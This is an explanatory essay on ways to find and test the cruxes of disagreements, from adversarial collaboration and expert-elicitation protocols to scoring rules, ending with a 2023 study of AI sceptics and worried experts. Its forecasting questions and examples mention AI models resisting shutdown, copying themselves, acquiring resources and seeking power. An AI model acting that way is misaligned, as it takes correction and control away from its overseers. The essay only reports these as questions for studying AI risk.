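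Dan, a CFAR staff member, expected double crux to be especially useful in cases such as two co-founders disagreeing about what their startup should focus on, or two members of an online forum disagreeing about whether to revive it or build a new one. These people share goals and a good deal of background. An AI company's lobbyist and a campaigner for an AI pause share much less, and the lobbyist may not be free to say what would change his mind.

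### Adversarial collaboration

Nadia and Owen could stop talking once they had found their question. In an adversarial collaboration, they would also have to run a study to answer it and publish the study together.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted adversarial collaboration because he disliked how scientists argue in journals, with a critique, a reply, and the critic's answer to the reply. In a 2003 article that Clark and Ferguson discuss in *Adversarial Collaborations*, he called controversy "a waste of effort" and complained that hardly anyone in these exchanges admits an error. Lee Jussim, who took part in the same discussion, strongly disagreed because he thinks the best way to correct the record is to try to correct it.

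In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) set out the rules for the method. They believed the method was new, but the journal's *Erratum* (2001) acknowledged that Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke had already done something similar.

They disagreed about a well-known puzzle. Linda is 31, outspoken and concerned about social justice. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. She can't be, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake a *conjunction effect*. Kahneman had found it even when he asked how many people fit each description instead of how probable it was, as long as different participants judged the two descriptions. Ralph Hertwig thought the word "and" caused the effect. "We invited friends and colleagues" means everyone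 in either group, and some participants might have read "bank tellers and active feminists" the same way. If so, they would not be wrong to give a larger number for that description.

Hertwig proposed a clearer phrase, "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", and predicted that the effect would vanish. Kahneman predicted that it would not. Both expected it to vanish with "bank tellers who are" feminists. Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, collected the data. Participants estimated how many of 100 people like Linda would fit one of the descriptions. In the first experiment they also judged one unrelated group, high-school teachers. Hertwig then proposed an experiment with no unrelated group, and Kahneman one with five, which participants had to rank before giving any numbers. These were the average estimates:

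| Description | One unrelated group | None (Hertwig's design) | Five (Kahneman's design) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Bank tellers "who are" feminists | 34.6 | 23.1 | not tested |

Kahneman correctly predicted the results for the "and are" wording in the first and third experiments, and Hertwig did in the second. In the first experiment, both were wrong about the "who are" wording, and a similar story about a man called James produced no conjunction effect.

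Each man then wrote his own interpretation. Kahneman considered Hertwig's explanation "conclusively rejected" by two of the experiments but called the other result a complete surprise. Hertwig accepted that ambiguity had mattered less in those two experiments but maintained that it explained the other result well. Nobody had predicted that the unrelated groups would matter so much, so the agreed predictions could not settle how to interpret this. Twenty years later, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar et al., 2021) repeated the test with 1,032 people. According to FORRT's replication list entry for *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, it found a conjunction effect for Linda but not for James, and no support for Hertwig's explanation.

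Mellers and her co-authors drew up suggestions for others, partly from their own mishaps. The main ones are:

- If the disagreement is deep, a trusted colleague acts as arbiter, referees disputes, and collects and controls the data.
- Before the first study, each side names results that would change its mind "at least to some extent", and says how it would interpret results that went against it. The arbiter records the answers, so that nobody can misremember them.
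- Everyone accepts in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each side may propose one more experiment.
- They publish a single article. If they still disagree, each side adds its own discussion, and the arbiter enforces a length limit agreed beforehand.
- If one side stops cooperating, the arbiter may publish with the other and must report what happened.

The rule about unwelcome results can bring out objections before a test is run, which an update condition alone may not. Suppose a sceptic says he would worry more if a test showed an AI model resisting shutdown. Asked how he would interpret such a result, he might admit he would first suspect that the testers had prompted the model to resist. The two sides can then design a test that rules this out. Without the question, he would have raised the objection only after seeing the result, and his opponents would have called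 it an excuse.

In a debate, each debater tries to persuade an audience, usually with existing evidence, and has no reason to say what would count against their own side. Partners in double crux do say this, but only to each other, and they may not test the question. An adversarial collaboration takes far more work, but it produces new evidence and a public record of what each side said beforehand.

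### What happens to the collaborators' beliefs

Researchers have since used adversarial collaboration to study subjects including financial losses, consciousness and the rigidity of political beliefs. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), Isch, Tetlock and Clark contacted 87 people involved in 18 projects, and 29 people from 13 projects replied. Almost all said they would take part in an adversarial collaboration again. About 34% described some change in their beliefs, 24% described none, and the researchers classed the other 41% as "complicated".

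None of the 29 scholars said the results had favoured the other side, though they often said the results had favoured their own. Five complained that their opponents had not moved far enough. If everyone judged fairly, and both sides were equally likely to reply, about as many people should have reported losing as winning. Isch and colleagues suggest motivated reasoning as one explanation. But people whose theories did well may also have been keener to reply, and nobody from an abandoned project replied. The researchers also had no measurements of belief from before and after, so they relied on what people remembered.

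Replication Index's *Scoring Adverserial Collaborations* (2026) is harsher, arguing that the few existing projects have not overcome people's biases and often end without a decisive result. But an arbiter of several projects told Isch and colleagues that the results tended to show both sides had been exaggerating, so neither had reason to give up its position entirely. If that is right, a small change of mind was the correct response. Checking this would require each side's written forecasts of how far each result should change its view.

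AI risk is a harder subject than the Linda problem, because nobody can run an experiment on whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. The forum post *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk* warned that such a project could fail if both sides relied too much on thought experiments or took part only to prove each other wrong. A commenter expected few sceptics to care enough to join. The Forecasting Research Institute did recruit some for its 2023 collaboration, which used forecasts instead of experiments.

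### The ideological Turing test

None of these methods will work well if the two sides misunderstand each other. The *ideological Turing test* is a way to check whether they do. In the original Turing test, a computer passes if a judge who talks to it cannot reliably tell it from a human. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological version in a 2011 post on Econlib, after another economist, Paul Krugman, said that liberals could explain conservative views but conservatives could not explain liberal ones.

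Caplan, a libertarian, offered to join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was the impostor. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians. An impostor would pass if the judges picked him no more often than chance, which is one time in six. An AI sceptic could take the test by writing a case for worrying about AI, which worried researchers would try to tell apart from five sincere ones. A reader of Econlib described a simpler check from debates at the Long Now Foundation, where each debater had to restate the opponent's position to the opponent's satisfaction.

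Caplan thought passing was a sign of "objectivity and wisdom". Some of his readers saw other ways to pass. One pointed out that a person can repeat an argument without understanding why anyone believes it. Another expected people with minority views to have an advantage, because they hear the majority's views all the time. A former socialist said he could easily argue for socialism, which would reflect his past more than his objectivity. The judges must be people who really hold the view being imitated, because, as one reader suspected, a liberal posing as a conservative would fool other liberals more easily than he would fool conservatives.

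AI systems have made it even clearer that a good imitation proves little. *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* (2026) reports that people rated AI-written imitations of speakers on the BBC's *Question Time* above the speakers' real answers. An AI model can do this without having any political convictions. Likewise, a person who passes the test has shown that they can produce what the other side would say. That is useful to know before a collaboration begins, but it doesn't show that they have weighed the arguments fairly or that either side is right.

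Passing also doesn't show that he knows the other side's cruxes. A sceptic could write a convincing essay about the dangers of AI without knowing which finding would reassure its readers. Nadia and Owen could test this more directly by guessing each other's numbers before revealing them. If Owen guessed that Nadia would stay at 80% whatever the evaluators found, he would learn from her real numbers that she was much more open to evidence than he had thought.

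### Using AI to organise the dispute

An adversarial collaboration takes a lot of work before any experiment begins. The two sides have to work out what each claims, find where the claims conflict, and design a test that both think is fair. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) describes a collaboration that gave part of this work to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

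The dispute was about why people overestimate how many minority faces they see. *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation* describes earlier experiments in which a quarter of the faces in a display belonged to the minority. People overestimated the minority's share more when its faces were Black than when they were White. One possible reason is that a face stands out more if its group is also a minority in the viewer's everyday surroundings, and the two camps disagreed about whether surroundings had this effect.

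The researchers used the models to extract and organise each camp's claims, which helped identify the central disagreements. The models also drafted experiments. The human collaborators refined these into two and registered their plans in advance. They varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnic make-up of participants' communities. Participants generally overestimated the size of the minority, and did so more when the same group was a minority in their own community.

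After seeing the results, the two camps' levels of confidence in the key hypotheses moved closer together. This is a better outcome than most that Isch and colleagues heard about, but clear results from well-designed experiments could have brought the camps together even without the AI. Mellers and colleagues say they did not compare their method with an ordinary adversarial collaboration, and one dispute is not enough to show how often the method would succeed.

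*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) reports two controlled studies in which 879 people, in groups of three, decided how to divide real donations among charities. The AI facilitators did not significantly improve how the groups did. AI could still be useful for sorting out published claims and drafting experiments, since those tasks differ from guiding a live conversation.

Mellers and colleagues also suggest that an AI can act as an impartial observer and make the process seem fairer. This is plausible in a dispute about faces, where the AI's maker has nothing at stake. In a dispute about AI risk, the company that trained the model would itself be a stakeholder, and a campaigner would have good reason to object if the company's product defined the disagreement.

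## What do methods of expert judgement add?

Nadia and Owen had only each other to listen to, but someone studying the cruxes of 20 experts must decide whether the experts should see each other's answers, whether they should talk, and whether to combine their forecasts into one. Volcanologists, doctors and conservationists have faced the same choices, because they too need estimates they can't get from existing data.

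Suppose each of the 20 experts gives three numbers: the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100, the probability that evaluators will report by 2030 an AI that copies itself and evades shutdown, and the probability of catastrophe if evaluators do report this. Four well-known panel methods would treat these answers differently.

### Delphi: anonymous rounds

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed the Delphi technique in the late 1940s to collect expert opinion systematically. Experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously. A facilitator sends everyone a summary, usually the median, the spread and some of the reasons, and the experts then answer again. After a few rounds, the facilitator reports the final median. Anonymity prevents a famous professor from intimidating the others and lets anyone change an answer without embarrassment. But the experts learn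 only what the facilitator passes on, so, as OTexts' *The Delphi method* notes, a good facilitator makes a great difference.

*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999) reviews experiments comparing Delphi groups with other ways of combining judgements. Delphi groups did better than a simple pooling of separate judgements in 12 studies, worse in two and equally well in two. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two. They had no consistent advantage over other structured methods. Many laboratory experiments used simplified versions of Delphi, so the results may not apply to a panel of AI researchers.

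The book *Delphi Critique* made the more basic complaint that apparent consensus may be "manipulated group suggestion". If a sceptic moves from 1% to 3% after seeing a median of 5%, someone's reasons may have persuaded her, or she may have disliked being an outlier. For a study of cruxes, that difference matters more than the final median. The facilitator could get some evidence about which it was by sending half the panel only the reasons and the other half both the reasons and the numbers. If only the second half converged, that would suggest that seeing the numbers caused the convergence.

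### IDEA: talk, but don't agree

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each participant first looks into the question alone and gives a lowest plausible value, then a highest plausible value, then a best estimate. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* explains that asking for a range reduces overconfidence. The participants then see one another's anonymous answers and discuss them. Everyone gives a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these second estimates mathematically.

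The discussion is for sharing evidence and clearing up misunderstandings. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* used the method to look for emerging issues in biotechnology, and the organisers wanted participants to agree on what terms meant but did not ask them to agree on the scores. This would suit the question about evaluators, because panellists who had pictured different kinds of escape could agree on one meaning and still give very different probabilities.

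Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the method on 14 future events on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. They divided 76 people with varying expertise into eight groups. The groups' pooled estimates were almost always more accurate than those of individuals, and the discussion improved both. In the replicability study, five groups of five people judged whether 25 findings from the social and behavioural sciences would hold up when other researchers repeated the work, and they were right 84% of the time. That figure doesn't show how much the protocol contributed, since five people who averaged their first guesses might also have done well.

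### The Sheffield framework: one agreed distribution

Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, for cases where someone needs a single answer from a group. Each expert writes down their judgements privately, and a facilitator turns them into a curve that shows how likely that expert thinks each value is. The group compares the curves and discusses why they differ. The facilitator then asks what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion, and the group agrees on one curve to represent that view.

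The University of Sheffield, which developed the SHELF framework, says that even an untrained facilitator should be able to run a competent session by following the published instructions carefully, but independent evidence is limited. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) compared three ways of combining the judgements of experts advising on a clinical trial. All three did better than the individual experts, and SHELF did best. But this was a single exercise, and another group or facilitator might have produced a different ranking.

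A panel of AI sceptics and worried experts probably wouldn't agree on one curve for the risk of catastrophe, or would settle on a compromise that none of them believed. The question about the impartial observer could still be useful if each person answered it alone. A sceptic might say that the observer would put the risk at 3%, although he puts it at 0.1%. The researcher could then ask what the sceptic knows, or assumes, that the observer doesn't.

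### Cooke's classical model: weights for past performance

Delphi and IDEA usually give everyone an equal say. Roger Cooke's "classical model" instead gives more weight to experts who do better on about ten *calibration questions*, which they answer alongside the real ones. These questions come from the experts' own field, and the organisers know the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't.

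For each quantity, an expert gives a low value that she thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high value it has a 5% chance of exceeding. If she judges her own uncertainty well, over 20 questions the truth should fall below her low value about once, above her high value about once, and between the middle value and each of the other two about nine times. Her *statistical accuracy* score is the probability that someone whose ranges were right would do at least this badly by chance. A separate information score rewards narrow ranges, because an expert can be accurate while giving ranges too wide to be useful. The model multiplies the two scores to set her weight, and it gives no weight to experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cutoff.

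Colson and Cooke (2018) report in *Expert elicitation* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies carried out between 2006 and 2015 were statistically accurate. An organiser who picks one expert by reputation therefore runs a considerable risk of choosing an inaccurate one.

Whether weighting solves the problem is harder to show. The obvious test compares the weighted panel with an equally weighted one on the calibration questions, but those questions also set the weights, so the comparison favours the weighted panel. A fair test has to use questions that played no part in setting them. The experts' answers to the real questions would be ideal, but the truth about those rarely comes to light, so researchers set aside some of the calibration questions. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report these results:

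| Test | Comparisons | Weighted panel did better in |
|---|---|---|
| Same questions set and test the weights | 33 | 32 |
| Robert Clemen: leave out one question at a time | 14 | 9 |
| Cooke: half the questions set the weights, the other half test them | 26 | 20 |
| Colson and Cooke: 80% set the weights, 20% test them | 33 | 26 |

Clemen's result of nine out of 14 could easily be due to chance. Two other critics, Lin and Cheng, also left out one question at a time. They found a significant advantage for weighting in 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they extended the analysis to 40.

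Cooke replied that leaving out one question at a time is unfair to his method, because each omission takes weight away from whoever was right about the omitted question. He gave the example of a coin that one expert thinks lands heads 80% of the time and another thinks lands heads 20% of the time. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts have done equally well, so they get equal weights and their joint forecast is 50%. If one tail is left out, the first expert looks better and gets four times the weight of the second, which moves the joint forecast to 68% heads. The tester then judges this forecast on the omitted tail, to which it gave only a 32% chance.

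The reply is sound within limits, and 26 out of 33 would happen only about once in 1,000 times if weighting made no difference. But in a study with ten calibration questions, the most common number, an 80–20 split leaves only two questions for the test. On unseen questions, the weighted panels scored about three-quarters as high as the equally weighted ones for statistical accuracy, but won because they scored twice as high for information. In one study, from San Diego, the equally weighted panel did better however many questions the researchers used to set the weights. Cooke also has a stake in the result, though he and Colson used code from an independent team and published the results study by study.

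For AI risk, performance weights would require a long extrapolation, because skill at forecasting 2027 may be a poor guide to skill at forecasting 2100. The weights might not favour either side much anyway, since the Forecasting Research Institute found superforecasters and experts equally accurate on its short-term questions. If the cutoff removed most of the worried experts, it would also remove the disagreement the organisers wanted to study. They would do better to keep everyone and publish each person's calibration results beside their cruxes, so that readers can decide how much those results matter.

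### Paying for honest probabilities

A *proper scoring rule* gives people a reason to report the probability they really believe, which the panel methods don't do by themselves. A scoring rule gives a forecast a numerical score based on the outcome, and it is proper if people get their best expected score by being honest.

As *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) notes, forecasting researchers usually use the Brier score. In its simplest form, it is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20% chance that evaluators will publish a certain finding by 2030. She is considering three forecasts:

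| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Score she should expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.2 × 0.9025 + 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.1825 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.25 |

Honesty wins, and this holds for any belief. If she believes *b* and reports *r*, her expected score is

b(1 − b) + (r − b)².

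She can't change the first part. The second part is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when *r* equals *b*.

Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome is essential. If the score were simply the gap, an expert who believed an event had a 20% chance would have an expected score of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 if she forecast 20%, but 0.2 if she forecast 0%. Since lower scores are better, she would do best to claim that the event was impossible.

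In practice, the incentive has weaknesses. A person who minds losses more than she enjoys gains may move her forecast towards 50%, where her score depends less on what happens. *Lossed in translation* describes an experiment with 183 students in Amsterdam, in which a rescaled version of the rule drew more truthful answers from such people. A prize for the top few forecasters instead encourages bold guesses, which occasionally win. Luck also matters so much on a single question that organisers need many questions to identify skill.

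The low probabilities in AI risk forecasts are a further problem. If a forecaster believed 3% but reported 0.38% (the two groups' medians for extinction), the expected penalty under a quadratic score would be (0.03 − 0.0038)², or about 0.0007. Hardly anyone would take trouble over a forecast to avoid so small a penalty. A logarithmic score, which is also proper, penalizes very low forecasts much more heavily if the event happens.

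### The branch that never happens

A crux needs a forecast for each possible answer, but only one answer will occur, so nobody can check the forecasts for the others. For example, if the evaluators publish their finding, nobody can check what the woman said about a world without it.

The scoring rule still works in principle, because respondents don't know in advance which forecast will count. But the less likely a forecast is to count, the weaker the incentive to report it honestly. Suppose a sceptic thinks a finding has a 1% chance of appearing, and would put the risk of catastrophe at 1% if it did. He wants to look open-minded, so he says he would put the risk at 50%. If the finding appeared and someone could score him, the exaggeration would add 0.49², or 0.24, to his expected penalty. Since he sees only a 1% chance of this happening, the expected added penalty today is 0.0024. Proper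 scoring therefore gives the weakest incentive for red flags, where people may be most tempted to make dramatic promises. The organisers could multiply the payment by 100 for a finding with a 1% chance, but they would then need a large budget in case it appeared.

Even when a forecast's condition is met, organisers can't score a prediction about 2100 soon enough to pay the forecaster, and they can't pay anyone after extinction. They can instead ask about a nearer outcome, such as whether a government will restrict AI development within two years of the finding. If they keep the distant outcome, they need to score forecasts against something other than what actually happens.

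### Reciprocal scoring: forecasting the other forecasters

For its distant questions, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring, a method Karger, Monrad and colleagues had set out shortly before in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). Under this method, organisers recruit forecasters with good records and divide them into two groups that cannot communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median forecast, and closer predictions earn larger prizes.

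The hope is that people will predict the other group's answer by working out the right one. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win money only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, none of them would gain by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, and expect anyone who does it to get the same result, their best plan is to do it too.

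To test the method, the researchers asked 1,284 people in early June 2021 to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They told one group that prizes would go to those closest to the truth, a second that prizes would go to those closest to a panel of superforecasters, and a third that prizes would be awarded at random. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were clearly more accurate than the third. When the researchers scored people's full ranges rather than their middle estimates, the group predicting the panel did slightly worse than the group predicting the truth.

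This shows that reciprocal scoring can make people try harder, but the questions were easy ones for the method. Someone predicting what superforecasters will say about the price of oil can look up the current price. AI risk has no comparable figure on which careful people can be expected to converge.

In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues also tried the method on questions that nobody could resolve. Two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 with and without policies such as a mask mandate. Without communicating, the teams ranked the policies in a very similar order (correlation 0.83). Later research supported parts of the ranking, such as the low place of bans on large gatherings, but was less favourable to stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had rated the best single policy.

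Agreement between the teams did not guarantee accuracy. Their combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but almost 379,000 people died. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The two teams had read many of the same models and news stories, so they could easily have made the same mistakes.

Karger and colleagues discuss several ways in which a forecaster could do well without giving an honest and careful answer:

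- She could adjust her forecast towards a bias she expects in the other group.
- She could ignore evidence that the other group is unlikely to know about.
- She could guess lazily if she expects the others to do so.
- She could agree on answers with a friend in the other group.

Some of these problems have remedies. Organisers can keep the teams' membership secret and give separate prizes for good written reasons. Large teams also make private evidence less of a problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. But in an anonymous survey after the COVID-19 exercise, seven of the 19 respondents admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief. On average, they put the difference at about 15%.

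Expected bias is the hardest of these to fix for AI, because each camp already expects the other to be biased. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% and has to predict the worried group's answer should say something like 12% or 20%. His score then measures how well he understands his opponents and gives him no reason to be careful about his own belief. If he has to predict a mixed group's answer, he is rewarded for choosing a middle value, and a lone expert who has noticed something important would lose money by reporting it.

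Reciprocal scoring is therefore useful as a supplement to people's own forecasts but shouldn't replace them. In a crux study, each side could give its own conditional forecasts without payment, then earn a prize for predicting the other side's. This would be a scored version of the guessing game suggested for Nadia and Owen. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues proposed a related use, testing how well people predict which questions others will judge most informative. This could be an inexpensive way to find candidate cruxes that both sides would take seriously.

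### The Bayesian truth serum: surprisingly common answers

The psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed a different substitute for the truth in 2004. His "Bayesian truth serum" is for multiple-choice questions about people's own opinions, where only the respondent knows the right answer. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what percentage of respondents will choose each option. An answer then scores

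log (actual share ÷ typical predicted share),

where the typical prediction is a geometric mean. Answers that are more common than people predicted earn a positive score, and answers that are less common earn a negative one.

Suppose a survey asks whether a report of self-copying AI would at least double the respondent's estimate of the risk. If 40% say yes and the typical prediction was 30%, "yes" scores log(40 ÷ 30), or about +0.29. The score is positive even though most people said no, so the method does not simply reward the majority view.

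To reward honesty, the method relies on people treating their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Suppose people who would say yes expect 45% of respondents to say yes, while people who would say no expect only 25% to. A woman who would say yes knows that people who would say no make lower predictions than hers, so she expects the average prediction to be about 34%. That is below the 45% she expects to say yes, so she expects "yes" to be surprisingly common. A man who would say no expects 75% to say no and the average prediction for "no" to be about 70%, so he expects "no" to be surprisingly common. Both therefore expect to do best by telling the truth.

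Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, tested this by asking 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognised. A third of the items did not exist. The researchers offered $25 each to the top third of scorers in one group and to randomly chosen winners in another. People whose payment depended on their scores claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items and about as many of the real ones. The effect was larger when the researchers also offered everyone ten cents for each item they claimed to know. The method also did better than asking people to sign an honesty oath.

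The researchers had told participants that the scoring rewarded honesty and that a leading scientific journal had published it, which alone might have made people careful. But in another of their experiments, people who got the payments without an explanation also claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on. Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017) found in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* that the method also improved honesty in much larger surveys, in cases where they knew roughly what honest answers would look like overall.

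These tests concern simple facts about oneself, whereas an update condition is a guess about how one's views would change. The truth serum would pay people to report that guess honestly, but it wouldn't make the guess more accurate.

Its assumptions may also fail. Weaver and Prelec doubt that real people start from a shared prior belief and update it as the theory requires, and they note that honesty is not the only stable way to play the game. The incentive also depends on people being unsure what others think. If everyone has read last year's survey and predicts the shares correctly, every answer, honest or not, scores about zero.

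An organised group could also cheat. If campaigners made up a fifth of the respondents in the earlier survey, where 40% say yes, they could all answer yes and predict that only 1% of respondents would. If everyone else predicted 30%, the typical prediction would fall to about 15% and the score for "yes" would rise from 0.29 to 0.97. The full version of the method also scores the predictions, so the campaigners would lose money on theirs, but this would not deter them if they cared more about the headline than the money.

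### Twenty experts or two thousand people

With 20 experts, the organisers can ask for several hours of each person's time. IDEA is the best starting point, because it lets the experts agree on what the questions mean without having to agree on the answers. The organisers could borrow anonymous feedback from Delphi, paying special attention to the reasons of people at the extremes. They could use about ten calibration questions to find out who gives ranges that are too narrow. They could also offer each camp a prize for predicting the other's conditional forecasts. The truth serum fits less well, because its theory assumes that no one person can noticeably change the overall percentages, and in a group of 20 each answer moves them by five percentage points.

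A survey of 2,000 people avoids that problem, but it makes long discussions impractical. Several rounds would also be risky, because half the experts dropped out of the 2022 tournament. A short questionnaire could combine a few structured cruxes with some questions that will resolve within a year, scored with a proper scoring rule. The truth serum could cover multiple-choice questions that people may be tempted to answer insincerely, such as whether any finding would make them less worried.

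Most of these methods combine the experts' answers, which can hide the disagreement a crux study is looking for. Suppose one expert expects AGI between 2028 and 2034, and another between 2070 and 2100. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* describes the usual practice of averaging the low values and the high values separately. The result is 2049 to 2067, a misleadingly narrow range that neither expert thinks likely. Colson and Cooke report that such averages failed a standard test of statistical accuracy in 18 of the 33 studies. Averaging the two experts' full distributions would at least preserve both periods and the gap between them.

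Averaging can also hide cruxes. Suppose all 20 experts put the risk at 15%, and the organisers ask what they would believe after an AI system had killed several thousand people. Ten say 25%, because it would show that AI is dangerous. The other ten say 5%, because it would frighten governments into acting. The event would split the panel into two camps 20 points apart, but the average would still be 15%, so a report that gave only averages would make the event look irrelevant. To show such splits, the organisers have to keep each person's answers together and publish them, without names if necessary, alongside any average.

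## What happened when AI sceptics and worried experts searched for cruxes?

The Forecasting Research Institute brought AI sceptics and worried experts together in April and May 2023. Rosenberg and colleagues wanted to know why the groups in the 2022 tournament had disagreed so much, and which developments by 2030 might bring them closer. The institute kept each person's answers and published many of them under aliases. These show differences within each side as well as between them. The forecasts date from the weeks after GPT-4 came out, so they don't show what the participants believe now.

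### Eight weeks of discussion

The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. All of them had stood out for their reasoning in the 2022 tournament, where they put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well. The organisers expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. The search for them began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the study.

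The organisers asked the sceptics to read Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century*, a series of essays about AI, along with other material that Open Philanthropy staff recommended. Most sceptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which the two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these hour-long calls and also stepped in a few times when discussions turned hostile.

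The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Their roughly 250 ideas for cruxes became 37 questions, 33 quick and four longer. All but one of the questions were about events by 2030, and the exception was about economic growth up to 2070.

### How far the forecasts moved

The median sceptic's estimate of the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, however, so it isn't clear that they became more worried as a group. At the start, the highest estimate among the sceptics was 3% and the lowest in the other group was 4%. At the end, these figures were 2% and 2.4%, so the groups still didn't overlap.

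Nobody in the worried group raised their estimate. Of the six who lowered it, three gave the political reasons already mentioned, which had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. A fourth went from 65% to 55%, partly because they came away from the discussions thinking that AI might take over without quickly wiping people out. A fifth had been guided by what happened to other human species after *Homo sapiens* appeared, and found that their fate was less bleak than expected. The sixth gave no reason.

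Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, one only corrected a typing error and one made no change. One of the five had started at 0.000001%. On a call, this person guessed that they had a 50% chance of changing their forecast in the next seven years, and that any change would almost certainly be upwards. They then realised that their present forecast must be too low, as the averaging rule implies, and multiplied it by ten. They later multiplied it by ten again, with "very little in the way of logic".

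Excluding the typing error, 15 of the 22 people changed their forecasts, compared with a third of the scholars who told Isch and colleagues whether their collaborations had changed their beliefs. But few of the 15 moved much closer to the other side.

The two groups still disagreed when the organisers asked about an outcome that didn't depend on whether a few people survived, AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The median worried participant said 32% and the median sceptic 1%. These forecasts are closer than the ones for existential catastrophe, but still differ 32-fold.

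### The best cruxes on each side

The researchers ranked the questions by *value of information*, which is how much a person expects the answer to change their forecast. Someone at 0.1% is already nearly certain there will be no catastrophe, so even a very good question has a small value for them. To compare the groups, the researchers also expressed each value as a percentage of what the person would gain from an oracle, an imaginary source that reveals for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

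These were the leading questions about events by 2030:

| Event | Chance it happens | Risk if it does | Risk if it does not | Percentage of oracle's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sceptics** | | | | |
| The median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament puts the AI risk at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 0.02% | 1.15% |
| Top superforecasters see a 90% chance that technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% | 0.45% |
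| An AI heavily influences a democratic election on its own initiative | 0.3% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| Developers try to disable an AI that cost at least $10 million, after it seeks power | 5% | 0.2% | 0.12% | 0.04% |
| **Worried participants** | | | | |
| At least three of five named AI safety researchers say their estimate of the risk has halved | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 2.43% |
| Two major powers declare war on each other and fight for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% | 2.04% |
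| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1.35% |
| A panel that the worried group chooses agrees that there is a theoretical way to make AI do what people intend | 5% | 2% | 23.8% | 1.51% |

Each figure is a separate median, often from a different person, so the figures in a row don't have to satisfy the averaging rule. The questions are ordered by raw value, so the percentages are sometimes out of order. The worried group's top five also included the ten-minute version of the METR question.

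The lists reflect what each group argued about. Many sceptics thought killing every human would be extremely hard, so it makes sense that they wanted to know whether anyone would have the technology to do it. The worried group was more interested in whether researchers could control advanced AI. Investigating one group's doubts would generally do little to change the other group's minds.

The METR question may be an exception. It ranked only eighth for the sceptics by raw value, but it would have ranked second, at 0.90%, by percentage of the oracle's value. The two rankings differ because the typical values come from different people, so it is hard to say how strong a crux the question was for the sceptics as a group.

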